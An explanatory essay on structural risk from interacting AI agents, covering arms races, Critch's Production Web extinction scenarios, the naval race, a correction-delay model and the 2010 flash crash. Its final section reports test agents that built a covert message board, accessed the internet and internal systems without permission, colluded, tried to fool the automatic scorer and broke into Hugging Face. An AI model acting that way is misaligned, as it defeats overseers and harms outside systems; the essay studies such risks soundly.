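# Structural risk from interacting agents: how AI could speed up arms races, competition and economies that no longer serve people

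## What structural risk means and how AI enters the argument

Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations among agents, rather than from the malfunction or malice of any one of them. An agent is anything that makes choices and acts on them, such as a person, a company, a state or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Climate change is the usual example. Hardly anyone burns fuel in order to warm the planet, and the engines work as intended, yet the planet warms. In writing on AI, the term covers arms races that leave every state less safe and commercial competition that pushes developers to release systems too early. Some researchers extend it to an economy that keeps growing while it serves human wants less and less.

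### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to AI policy in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, such as by making a fake video to disrupt politics. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes everyone's incentives, and how those incentives shape decisions about the technology.

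Their test is whether a change in one agent, such as a deterred criminal or a more careful engineer, would greatly reduce the chance of harm. It should if the problem is misuse or an accident, but a structural risk would stay roughly the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Its interlocking timetables worked as designed, but they forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In one prominent interpretation, which historians still contest, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war.

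The same event can be described as an accident, as misuse or as a structural problem. In early 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. One could call that misuse, at least in the broad sense of unethical use. A structural description would include the pressure on the engineers to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because its market prospects were poor. Other engineers in the same position might well have made the same choice. Each description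 also suggests a different remedy: better sensors, punishment of the people responsible, or regulation and liability rules that change companies' incentives.

In the Uber case, existing pressures shaped a decision about AI, but AI can also change the pressures that decision-makers face. Nuclear deterrence rests on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, the other state could lose that confidence, and even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

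### Where the boundary lies

Researchers disagree about what "structural risk" includes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed category. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it.

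Others do use the term as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) uses "systemic" for much the same thing and counts the AI race itself as one such risk. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the large majority of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) is structural. Krueger objects to the word "accident" partly because it excuses developers for disasters that were foreseeable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had the opposite impression in the discussion under Krueger's post. He said that people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong.

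*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) gives the widest definition, covering all the dynamics that arise when advanced AI interacts with the surrounding social and technical system, including chains of events, incentives and inequalities of power. Kilian sorts these into social causes that precede an AI hazard, AI causes that precede it, and harmful feedback loops. The scheme is broad enough to include even the design of a bioweapon with AI, and Kilian concedes that structural risks are hard to disentangle and clearer as a perspective.

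*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, defines structural risk narrowly. It limits the term to harms among several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Read strictly, this definition excludes the Uber crash, because one engineer could probably have saved the victim by leaving the brake on. The crash qualifies only if we ask how often such crashes happen across an industry under pressure. That is probably the better question, because structural causes affect how often a harm occurs, and replacing one engineer does little to change that.

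### How sensible choices add up to a bad result

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a situation where each party chooses sensibly but all end up worse off. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system carefully or rush it out. The points in the table are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

| | B tests carefully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests carefully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
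| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by rushing whether B tests carefully (4 against 3) or rushes too (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested carefully. Neither has made a mistake or wished the other harm.

The table also contains an externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone other than the person making a decision. Whoever rushes gains 1 point, and the rival loses 2. In a real race, much of the loss would fall on outsiders. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, says that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefit goes to society at large.

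The strength of the trap depends on the numbers. A fine of more than 1 point for rushing removes it. So does moderate concern for the other side. If each developer gives the rival's points more than half the weight of its own, the 2 points the rival loses outweigh the 1 point gained by rushing. Repetition can also help if each developer stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. Rushing first then gains a developer 1 extra point once but loses it 1 point in every later round, so it has no reason to rush if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. Fines and repetition both work only if someone can see who rushed.

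A game played over time can contain feedback loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction. Kilian gives the example of the AI race, in which companies speed up deployment to stay ahead, governments invest public money for national security, and that money intensifies the commercial race. A correcting loop pushes a system back toward a given state, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Lawsuits and safety rules can do this in a market when they make harmful products unprofitable. Most real systems contain both kinds of loop, and the outcome depends on which is stronger and which acts sooner.

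Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, extended the dilemma from two players to many. He describes a "multipolar trap", in which competition over one thing rewards whoever sacrifices some other value to get ahead. Competitors who make the sacrifice displace those who refuse. Once everyone has made it, no one's relative position has improved, and everyone has lost what they gave up. He named the pattern Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice. He suggested that the world is not already much worse because of spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can do, the need to satisfy human customers and workers, and coordination through governments and custom. He feared that technology would weaken several of these. His argument does depend on competitors being almost entirely selfish, and in the table the dilemma disappeared when each side gave the other's interests half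 the weight of its own. With many competitors, though, those who care about others have to survive long enough for their concern to matter.

A multipolar trap needs several powers, because one dominant power would have no one to race against. Alexander hopes for a single entity that would restrain competition to protect human values, but the outcome would then depend on that entity's goals. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power as about equally dangerous. Under present practice, they put the chances of each causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% and 18.0% respectively, with margins of error that largely overlap. With pragmatic countermeasures, the estimates fell to 7% and 11%. These are averages of personal judgements, and the experts may have imagined quite different countermeasures, so the gap between 7% and 11% deserves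 little weight.

Intent alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what the person or organization it works for wants. It concerns a system and its owner, while the dilemma arises between owners. If A and B each hand the decision to a perfectly loyal system, and each cares only about its own points, both systems will rush. Shah and colleagues likewise reserve "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent, and class most failures to align many systems with many people as structural. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that even agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate because of unequal information alone.

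### The argument and the objections to it

The idea of structural risk is older than the term. In Robin Hanson's 2001 growth model, machine intelligence has Malthusian effects, meaning that population grows until incomes fall towards subsistence. Alexander followed his 2014 essay with *Ascended Economy?* (2016), about economic activity that drifts away from human control until no connection remains. Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought the idea of structure into AI policy in 2019. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "robust agent-agnostic process", which keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. Clarke and Whittlestone consider this essentially the same idea. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises this scenario as AI displacing people from paid work until they cannot afford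 to live, with many agents involved and no single decisive event.

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), the research group AI Impacts reduces the case to two premises. The first is that competition can produce outcomes that none of the parties wants. This happens when competition selects for any behaviour that survives well, or when the stakes are so high that the best strategies of well-meaning actors endanger everyone, as with nuclear weapons. The second premise is that AI will intensify the relevant competitions.

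A longer version, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), gives everyday examples of the second premise. Shoppers now don't compare prices closely enough to punish a company for charging more because it treats its workers well. AI tools that compare every product could change that, and many workers would then lose a lot so that customers could save a little. A pesticide maker already has reason to choose a cheaper, more dangerous product. With AI, it could search for pesticides that work better, and also for ones whose harm is harder to trace to the company. The pesticide example is more worrying because AI would make offenders harder to catch as well as weakening their motive for restraint.

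AI Impacts also gives two counterarguments. One is that AI could ease destructive competition as well as worsen it, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. Better information about who leads an arms race can calm the race, since racing hard makes sense mainly while the winner is in doubt. AI agents that respond to attacks could make a nuclear stand-off either more or less stable. But counting the competitions eased and worsened would not show whether AI had made the world safer. If AI calmed a thousand markets and destabilized one nuclear stand-off, the world could still be in more danger. AI's effect matters most in the competitions with the highest stakes, where evidence is hardest to get.

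The other counterargument is that AI Impacts knows of no case in which such dynamics produced an outcome bad enough to threaten humanity. This record deserves some weight, since people have competed with new technologies many times, but less than it first seems to, because nobody would have survived to record a case that ended humanity. The expert estimates do not settle whether such dynamics could threaten humanity either, because Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, and a single very destructive hurricane can cost that much. There is little direct evidence from AI agents. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines tacit collusion and the strategic withholding of information among AI agents in controlled simulations. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for such agents, judged in March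 2026 that their structural risks were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised.

Someone could also accept both premises but deny that they single out AI. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher in 2024, calls the argument a generic "force multiplier" claim, on the grounds that any technology, including electricity, amplifies what people do, including conflict.

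The objection works if AI amplifies harm and correction equally. As an illustration, suppose some harm would grow by 4% a year if left alone, but courts, regulators and public pressure remove 6% a year, so it shrinks by 2%. If AI doubles both rates, the harm shrinks by 4% a year, which is an improvement. If AI doubles only the growth, the harm rises by 2% a year. AI might also take over some of the decisions of boards and regulators, which electricity did not do. In the scenario one commenter describes under the post, shareholders who see a chief executive wrongly overrule an AI adviser will trust the adviser more next time, until competition makes its advice hard to refuse.

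To be sound, the argument therefore needs evidence that AI worsens the competitions with the highest stakes, and that the damage could grow large enough to threaten humanity. It also has to explain why people would fail to correct the problem. Speed is one possible explanation. Another of AI Impacts' ten arguments is that people need time to make deliberate choices, so they have little real control over events that move fast enough. The same list includes the reply that AI may also speed up the processes through which people take part in decisions.

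## Processes that continue whichever agents carry them out

People may also fail to correct a structural harm because they deal with one participant at a time. If a reckless company closes and a rival takes over its customers and methods, the closure achieves little. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) used the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process to describe this difficulty, and developed it with help from the researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert.

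Critch illustrates an agent-agnostic process with a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different points, and those at the back mostly follow, so no particular person has the role of leader or follower. The walk is also robust, because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Critch adds that talking the whole group out of going can be easier than talking one member out of it. He suspects that the same is true of some processes that could end in human extinction. Aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

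The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, but nobody in Critch's stories about AI wants the outcome, so something other than a shared plan has to keep the process going.

### The Production Web

The main story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflow and messages, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive.

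The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they develop an economy of their own. It includes suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this network, the "production web", needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops an "engineer-assistant" that can upgrade the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have retired their human workers with generous packages and replaced them with machines. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its own industry, but its actual objectives are encoded in a large and opaque set of numerical parameters left over from the early days of the software.

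For a while, very cheap goods are plentiful. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Courts are little help, because antitrust law judges companies by whether consumers gain, and consumers are gaining. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually run out, and humanity dies.

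Critch then changes who does what. In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in version 1c, banks and governments adapt better at first.

| | 1a | 1b | 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work that software takes over first** | Management | Engineering | Management |
| **Later software** | An assistant for engineering | An assistant for management | As in 1a |
| **Money** | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate themselves and keep the business |
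| **Governments** | Cannot follow what the companies do | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but compete to attract the companies |
| **Ending** | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In Version 1c, governments compete too. Countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom economically, so stricter countries must relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find no way to do it without fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

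Version 1d reaches the same ending much faster. A fictional company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to create organisations that run on software. Within 150 days, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and food, and early in the second year one of them brokers worldwide nuclear disarmament. Some then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Critch applies the same idea to war in his "Flash War" stories, where mutual deterrence replaces competition for business.

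The versions of the Production Web differ in the order of events and the parties involved, but in all of them machines take over more decisions, and people lose control and in the end die. Critch infers that the outcome comes from something all the versions share, which he identifies as competitive pressure to produce.

### Competition as a control loop

Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going. Competition is the control loop in the Production Web because it favours faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including those that rely on people. The outcome is therefore much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate themselves or lose business to automated competitors. Critch saw Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of structural risk as close to his own, but thought they had paid little attention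 to these loops.

Suppose ten companies of equal size share a market. Nine automate and grow by 10% a year, while the tenth refuses and stays the same size. After ten years its share has fallen from 10% to about 4%, so its refusal has barely affected how automated the market is. If a rule or an agreement removed the advantage of automating, the company would keep its share, and further refusals could have a larger combined effect. Competition thus acts as a correcting loop that restores the trend toward automation. The trend also reinforces itself, since each company that automates puts more pressure on the rest.

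*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story and separates two effects of competition. Competition pushes companies to automate their own work and to prefer automated partners, which close deals sooner. This preference helps explain how a closed network of companies could form. Companies in that network would no longer need people as workers or customers, so they would have no commercial reason to protect them.

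The companies in this retelling pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. The ending is also less certain. People might shut the companies down, though this would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine. They might instead have to fight the companies, or might die out before they could organise a defence. So even if competition reliably produced the closed network, the outcome could still depend on how people responded.

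### Two explanations of the same disaster

Critch explains the human extinction in his stories in two ways. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually removed people from control and eventually caused their extinction. Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the human body in different ways without contradicting each other.

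Someone who focuses on the agents would try to make sure that all of them care enough about keeping people alive and in charge, while someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary, but he admits that researchers still have to work out what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

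In a comment on the concept, Gilbert said that in the cases he had in mind, roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than the particular agents who fill them. He would therefore ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, before asking what any one firm might do. He thought disaster was most likely to come from market failures that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Such grounds would address a weakness in the story, where existing law looks for harm to consumers even though prices are falling.

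Some agent-agnostic processes are good, so the aim can't be to make them all fragile. A hospital's handover checklist, for example, can protect patients whoever is on duty. Critch finds many such processes in "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, and he also endorses a proposal for competition among private regulators of AI.

### How to test for robustness

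Critch wrote the versions of the Production Web to share an ending, so they can't show that the outcome is robust. At most they show that he could imagine several routes to it. He says that readers who find the stories easy to picture probably already find the market forces in them realistic. The versions all involve competitive pressure, but in each the companies also act on opaque objectives left over from early training. One could blame those objectives instead, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano did in reply.

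A reviewer who greatly admired Critch's post still found some of its assumptions unconvincing. The stories assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against those that automate. Critch also cites policy research that found competition has sometimes raised safety standards. If so, knowing that companies are under competitive pressure isn't enough to predict the outcome.

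A proper test of whether structure drives a process would remove an agent, or replace it with one that has different goals, and see whether the outcome returns. The goals must differ because a like-minded successor would probably carry on whatever the structure. It would also help to change the surrounding conditions while keeping the same agents. If structure drives the process, this should change the outcome even where replacing agents did not.

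Processes can be more or less robust to losing one of the agents that carry them out. Suppose a company with a tenth of the market stopped making a harmful product. If rivals replaced 90% of the lost output within a year, the process would be highly robust to losing that company. If they replaced only 20%, persuading companies one by one to stop could work fairly well.

*PublicAgent* (2025) reports a small-scale removal test on a system that divides the analysis of public data among several AI agents. Removing the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it caused between 243 and 280 complete failures. The system still produced answers without the agent that interprets the user's question or the one that writes the report, but the answers were worse. The remaining agents could not make up for a missing one, so this process was not robust. In a market, by contrast, someone else can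 often profit by replacing a participant who leaves.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found limited evidence of such failures among AI agents in deployed systems, but there are historical cases in which competition continued even as the people involved changed.

### A naval race under new leaders

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War, and both countries changed leaders during the race. Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 and aimed for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a much more powerful kind of battleship, and both navies then built ships of this type. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an article by the historian Dirk Bönker in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how the rivalry became open when a German law of 1908 raised construction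 to four large ships a year.

Britain's change of leaders comes fairly close to a test of whether the naval race depended on who was in charge. The Liberal Party won the 1906 election and wanted to spend less overall but more on social programmes. In late 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, proposed building only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser the following year. After the German law, the Admiralty wanted six dreadnoughts in 1909, while ministers who hoped to save money offered four. Winston Churchill, who sided with those ministers, later joked that they had "finally compromised on eight", as an article from the International Churchill Society (2017) recounts. The new government had started to slow shipbuilding, and fear of Germany seems to have made it speed up again. However, Bönker notes that many naval historians now give Germany a smaller part in British decisions, because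 Britain also had a worldwide empire to defend.

Churchill's own career looks at first like a second test. In 1908 he ridiculed the idea of a war with Germany. In October 1911 he became First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, and went on to obtain the largest naval budgets Parliament had ever voted. The Churchill Archives Centre describes him as an enthusiastic advocate of the race. David Lloyd George, who ran the Treasury throughout, had fought naval spending alongside Churchill in 1909. By early 1914, according to another article from the International Churchill Society (2015), he was one of the main opponents of Churchill's increases. Only the minister who changed office changed his opinion, as one would expect if Gilbert is right about roles.

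But Churchill had already changed his mind about the build-up by the time he reached the Admiralty, possibly because of a confrontation with Germany over Morocco that summer. If so, his appointment put a supporter in charge, and it doesn't show what a determined opponent would have done in the same job.

The German evidence is weaker still. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow came to doubt that Germany could afford both the largest army and the second-largest navy in Europe, and he resigned in 1909. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sought better relations with Britain. Shipbuilding continued under both men, but the build-up may have depended on Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval office throughout and could block any agreement. However, Bönker describes pressures that any successor to Tirpitz would have inherited, including a growing arms industry and a public that saw a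 powerful navy as a mark of national strength.

Even a clear result would cover only two governments over about fifteen years, but the Production Web would have to persist despite interference in many industries and countries at once.

Money had a clearer effect on the naval race than changes of leader did. In the debate on Britain's 1912 navy estimates, recorded in Hansard, one speaker credited the 1909 budget with paying for the expansion without further taxes or borrowing. German governments had increasing difficulty raising revenue and could not keep up. When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction. Germany had 26, about 58% of the British number and well short of the two-thirds it had planned.

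## How faster processes escape correction

The naval race between Britain and Germany lasted about fifteen years, which left time for elections, changes of mind and money troubles to affect it. If the same moves had taken fifteen minutes, nobody could have responded to them. AI could shorten many such processes, because software can negotiate, set prices and write code much faster than people can. Whether that makes them more dangerous depends on whether the ways of correcting them speed up too.

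If everything in the naval race had happened ten times faster, including the elections and the budget debates, the race would have ended the same way in a tenth of the time. An equal speed-up does raise the risk per year, because more happens each year. If every round of a contest carries a 1% risk of disaster, ten rounds a year carry a risk of nearly 10% a year, but the risk over any given number of rounds stays the same.

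The outcome can change when a process speeds up but the response to trouble doesn't. The important quantity is then the correction delay, which is the time from a harmful change until the response to it takes effect.

### A model of late correction

A short equation can show how much delay a system tolerates. The numbers used with it here are invented for illustration.

dx/dt = r·x(t) − c·x(t − τ)

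Here x(t) is the deviation at time t, or how far the system is from where it ought to be, such as the gap between a price and its normal level. The term dx/dt is how fast the deviation changes, r is the rate at which it would grow if left alone, and c is the strength of the correction. The correction delay is τ (tau), so the correction responds to the earlier deviation x(t − τ), much as a regulator might act on last month's accident reports.

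Without a delay, the deviation dies out whenever c is greater than r. With a delay, c must still be greater than r, and the delay must also be short enough:

τ < arccos(r/c) / √(c² − r²)

At this limit, the deviation keeps swinging back and forth by the same amount, because each correction arrives late and overshoots. Putting a steady swing into the equation gives its speed as √(c² − r²), in radians per day. During the delay, the swing covers an angle of arccos(r/c), the angle whose cosine is r/c. Dividing this angle by the speed gives the length of the delay. If c is twice r, the angle is 60 degrees, a sixth of a full cycle.

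| | Original system | Everything ten times faster | Everything except the review ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth rate r, per day** | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strength of correction c, per day** | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Correction delay τ** | 2 days | 0.2 days | 2 days |
| **Longest delay that works** | About 6 days | About 0.6 days | About 0.6 days |
| **Deviation** | Dies out | Dies out, ten times sooner | Grows |

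In the last column, a two-day human review that used to be enough now fails. Before the first correction takes effect, the deviation grows by 22% in the original system and to more than seven times its starting size in the faster one. Each correction responds to the deviation of two days earlier, so the corrections in the faster system are too small at first and too large later. The deviation reaches about 34 times its starting size on the sixth day. By the end of the eighth, it has swung to about 190 times that size in the opposite direction, as when a shortage turns into a glut.

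Stronger correction wouldn't help, because a stronger late response overshoots further. Doubling c from 2 to 4 in the faster system cuts the longest workable delay from about 14 hours to about 8. Weaker correction tolerates a longer delay, but in this model the limit always stays below 1/r. If the deviation grows at a rate of 1 a day, no correction that arrives more than a day late will work, whatever its strength. The review has to become faster instead, by a factor of at least 3.3 in this example.

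Real systems differ from the model in important ways. Growth usually reaches a limit, but some harms are irreversible, so a deviation that would eventually have died out can still do permanent damage first. People can also pause the process, which sets r to zero and gives a slow correction time to work.

### A price that doubled every three days

Two simple programs are enough to produce runaway growth. In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. The prices went up the next day, so Eisen tracked them and worked out the sellers' rules, as he recounted in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

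Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made profnath's copy slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order, so it charged enough to cover the cost. Each rule made some sense for the seller that used it. Together they raised the price by almost 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), so it doubled about every three days.

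The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because profnath had noticed the problem, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The other price soon fell to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price.

The climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 rounds. At a steady pace of one round a day, the error could have gone uncorrected for seven weeks. It did little harm, since nobody had to buy the book. At one round a minute, the same climb would have taken less than an hour, and a seller who checked once a day would have seen only the result. In most markets, a price that is too high drives buyers away and the seller lowers it. Neither program seems to have used sales data, so this correction was missing. A simple price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb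 instead.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, although no news explained the fall. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes.

The usual starting point is the official account of the 2010 flash crash, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote it in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

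High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle calls this the "hot potato" effect and argues that it sped up the large sale, because the program's target rose with trading volume. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the target would rise from 1,800 to 9,000, even if the extra trades were only the same contracts changing hands. The designers presumably meant the volume rule to keep sales within what the market could absorb, but during the crash heavy trading was a poor sign of how many people wanted to buy.

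By 2:45:28, the price of E-minis had dropped by nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, and offers to buy them had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, and by 2:55 it was back at its earlier level. A human official would have had about four minutes to notice the collapse, work out what was happening and act.

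Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent three minutes later. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other venues that had not necessarily coordinated with it, according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

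Something other than the pause may have ended the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, found that trade reports for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. When the lag reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling these reports as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. The finding is preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

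The cause of the fall is also disputed. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading others with orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues examined every recorded order and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider the official explanation consistent with the data. Another paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offers suggestive evidence that traders stopped evening out price differences between markets. But one of its authors says in an INSEAD Knowledge article that the true cause isn't understood.

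Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. Together with similar short-term traders, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their ordinary behaviour fits a structural explanation. According to the official account, however, the mutual fund company could probably have prevented that day's crash by setting a price limit. As with the Uber engineers and their brake, the structural question is how often such crashes would happen. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the probability of a crash depended on the ratio of fast traders who use up other people's offers to slower investors who trade on what they think shares are worth.

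### The Hugging Face incident

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In July 2026, AI agents that could make plans and persuade one another broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had meant each agent to work alone. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August.

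| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| **12–13 May** | Began leaving notes for one another during training | |
| **26 May** | Had reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| **27 June** | Used an improvised message board during a security test | Investigated an alert and found the board, but let the test continue |
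| **4–5 July** | Overloaded a shared internal service | Took the service offline and added restrictions |
| **7 July** | | Resumed the security tests |
| **8 July** | Set up a new message board | |
| **11–13 July** | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| **19 July** | Gained further access inside OpenAI | Received an alert about unusual activity |
| **20 July** | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in and stopped the tests |

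*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what happened on the new board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Those agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found the board. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

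OpenAI received the alert that led to the discovery eleven days after the new board started, and connected its agents with the break-in after twelve days. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection. By then the attack had faded, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. In the delay model, correction that comes twelve days late can work only if the deviation grows by less than about 8% a day. The comparison is rough because the supply of agents limited the growth, but hundreds of them joined the attack in a single day.

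Slow detection was only part of the reason for the delay, because OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't understand the board's significance in early July. Faster alarms would have helped little if the people who received them had again decided to let the tests continue.

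The board let the agents combine discoveries and reach results that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. When agents had little time left, others persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

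That near-unanimity is weaker evidence of group pressure than it might be among people. Nearly all the agents were copies of two models, so the 700 decisions to join were far from 700 independent judgements. Agents that found the board were also more likely than the rest to have been looking for ways to cheat. To measure the group's effect, researchers would have to give the same tasks to similar agents with and without a board.

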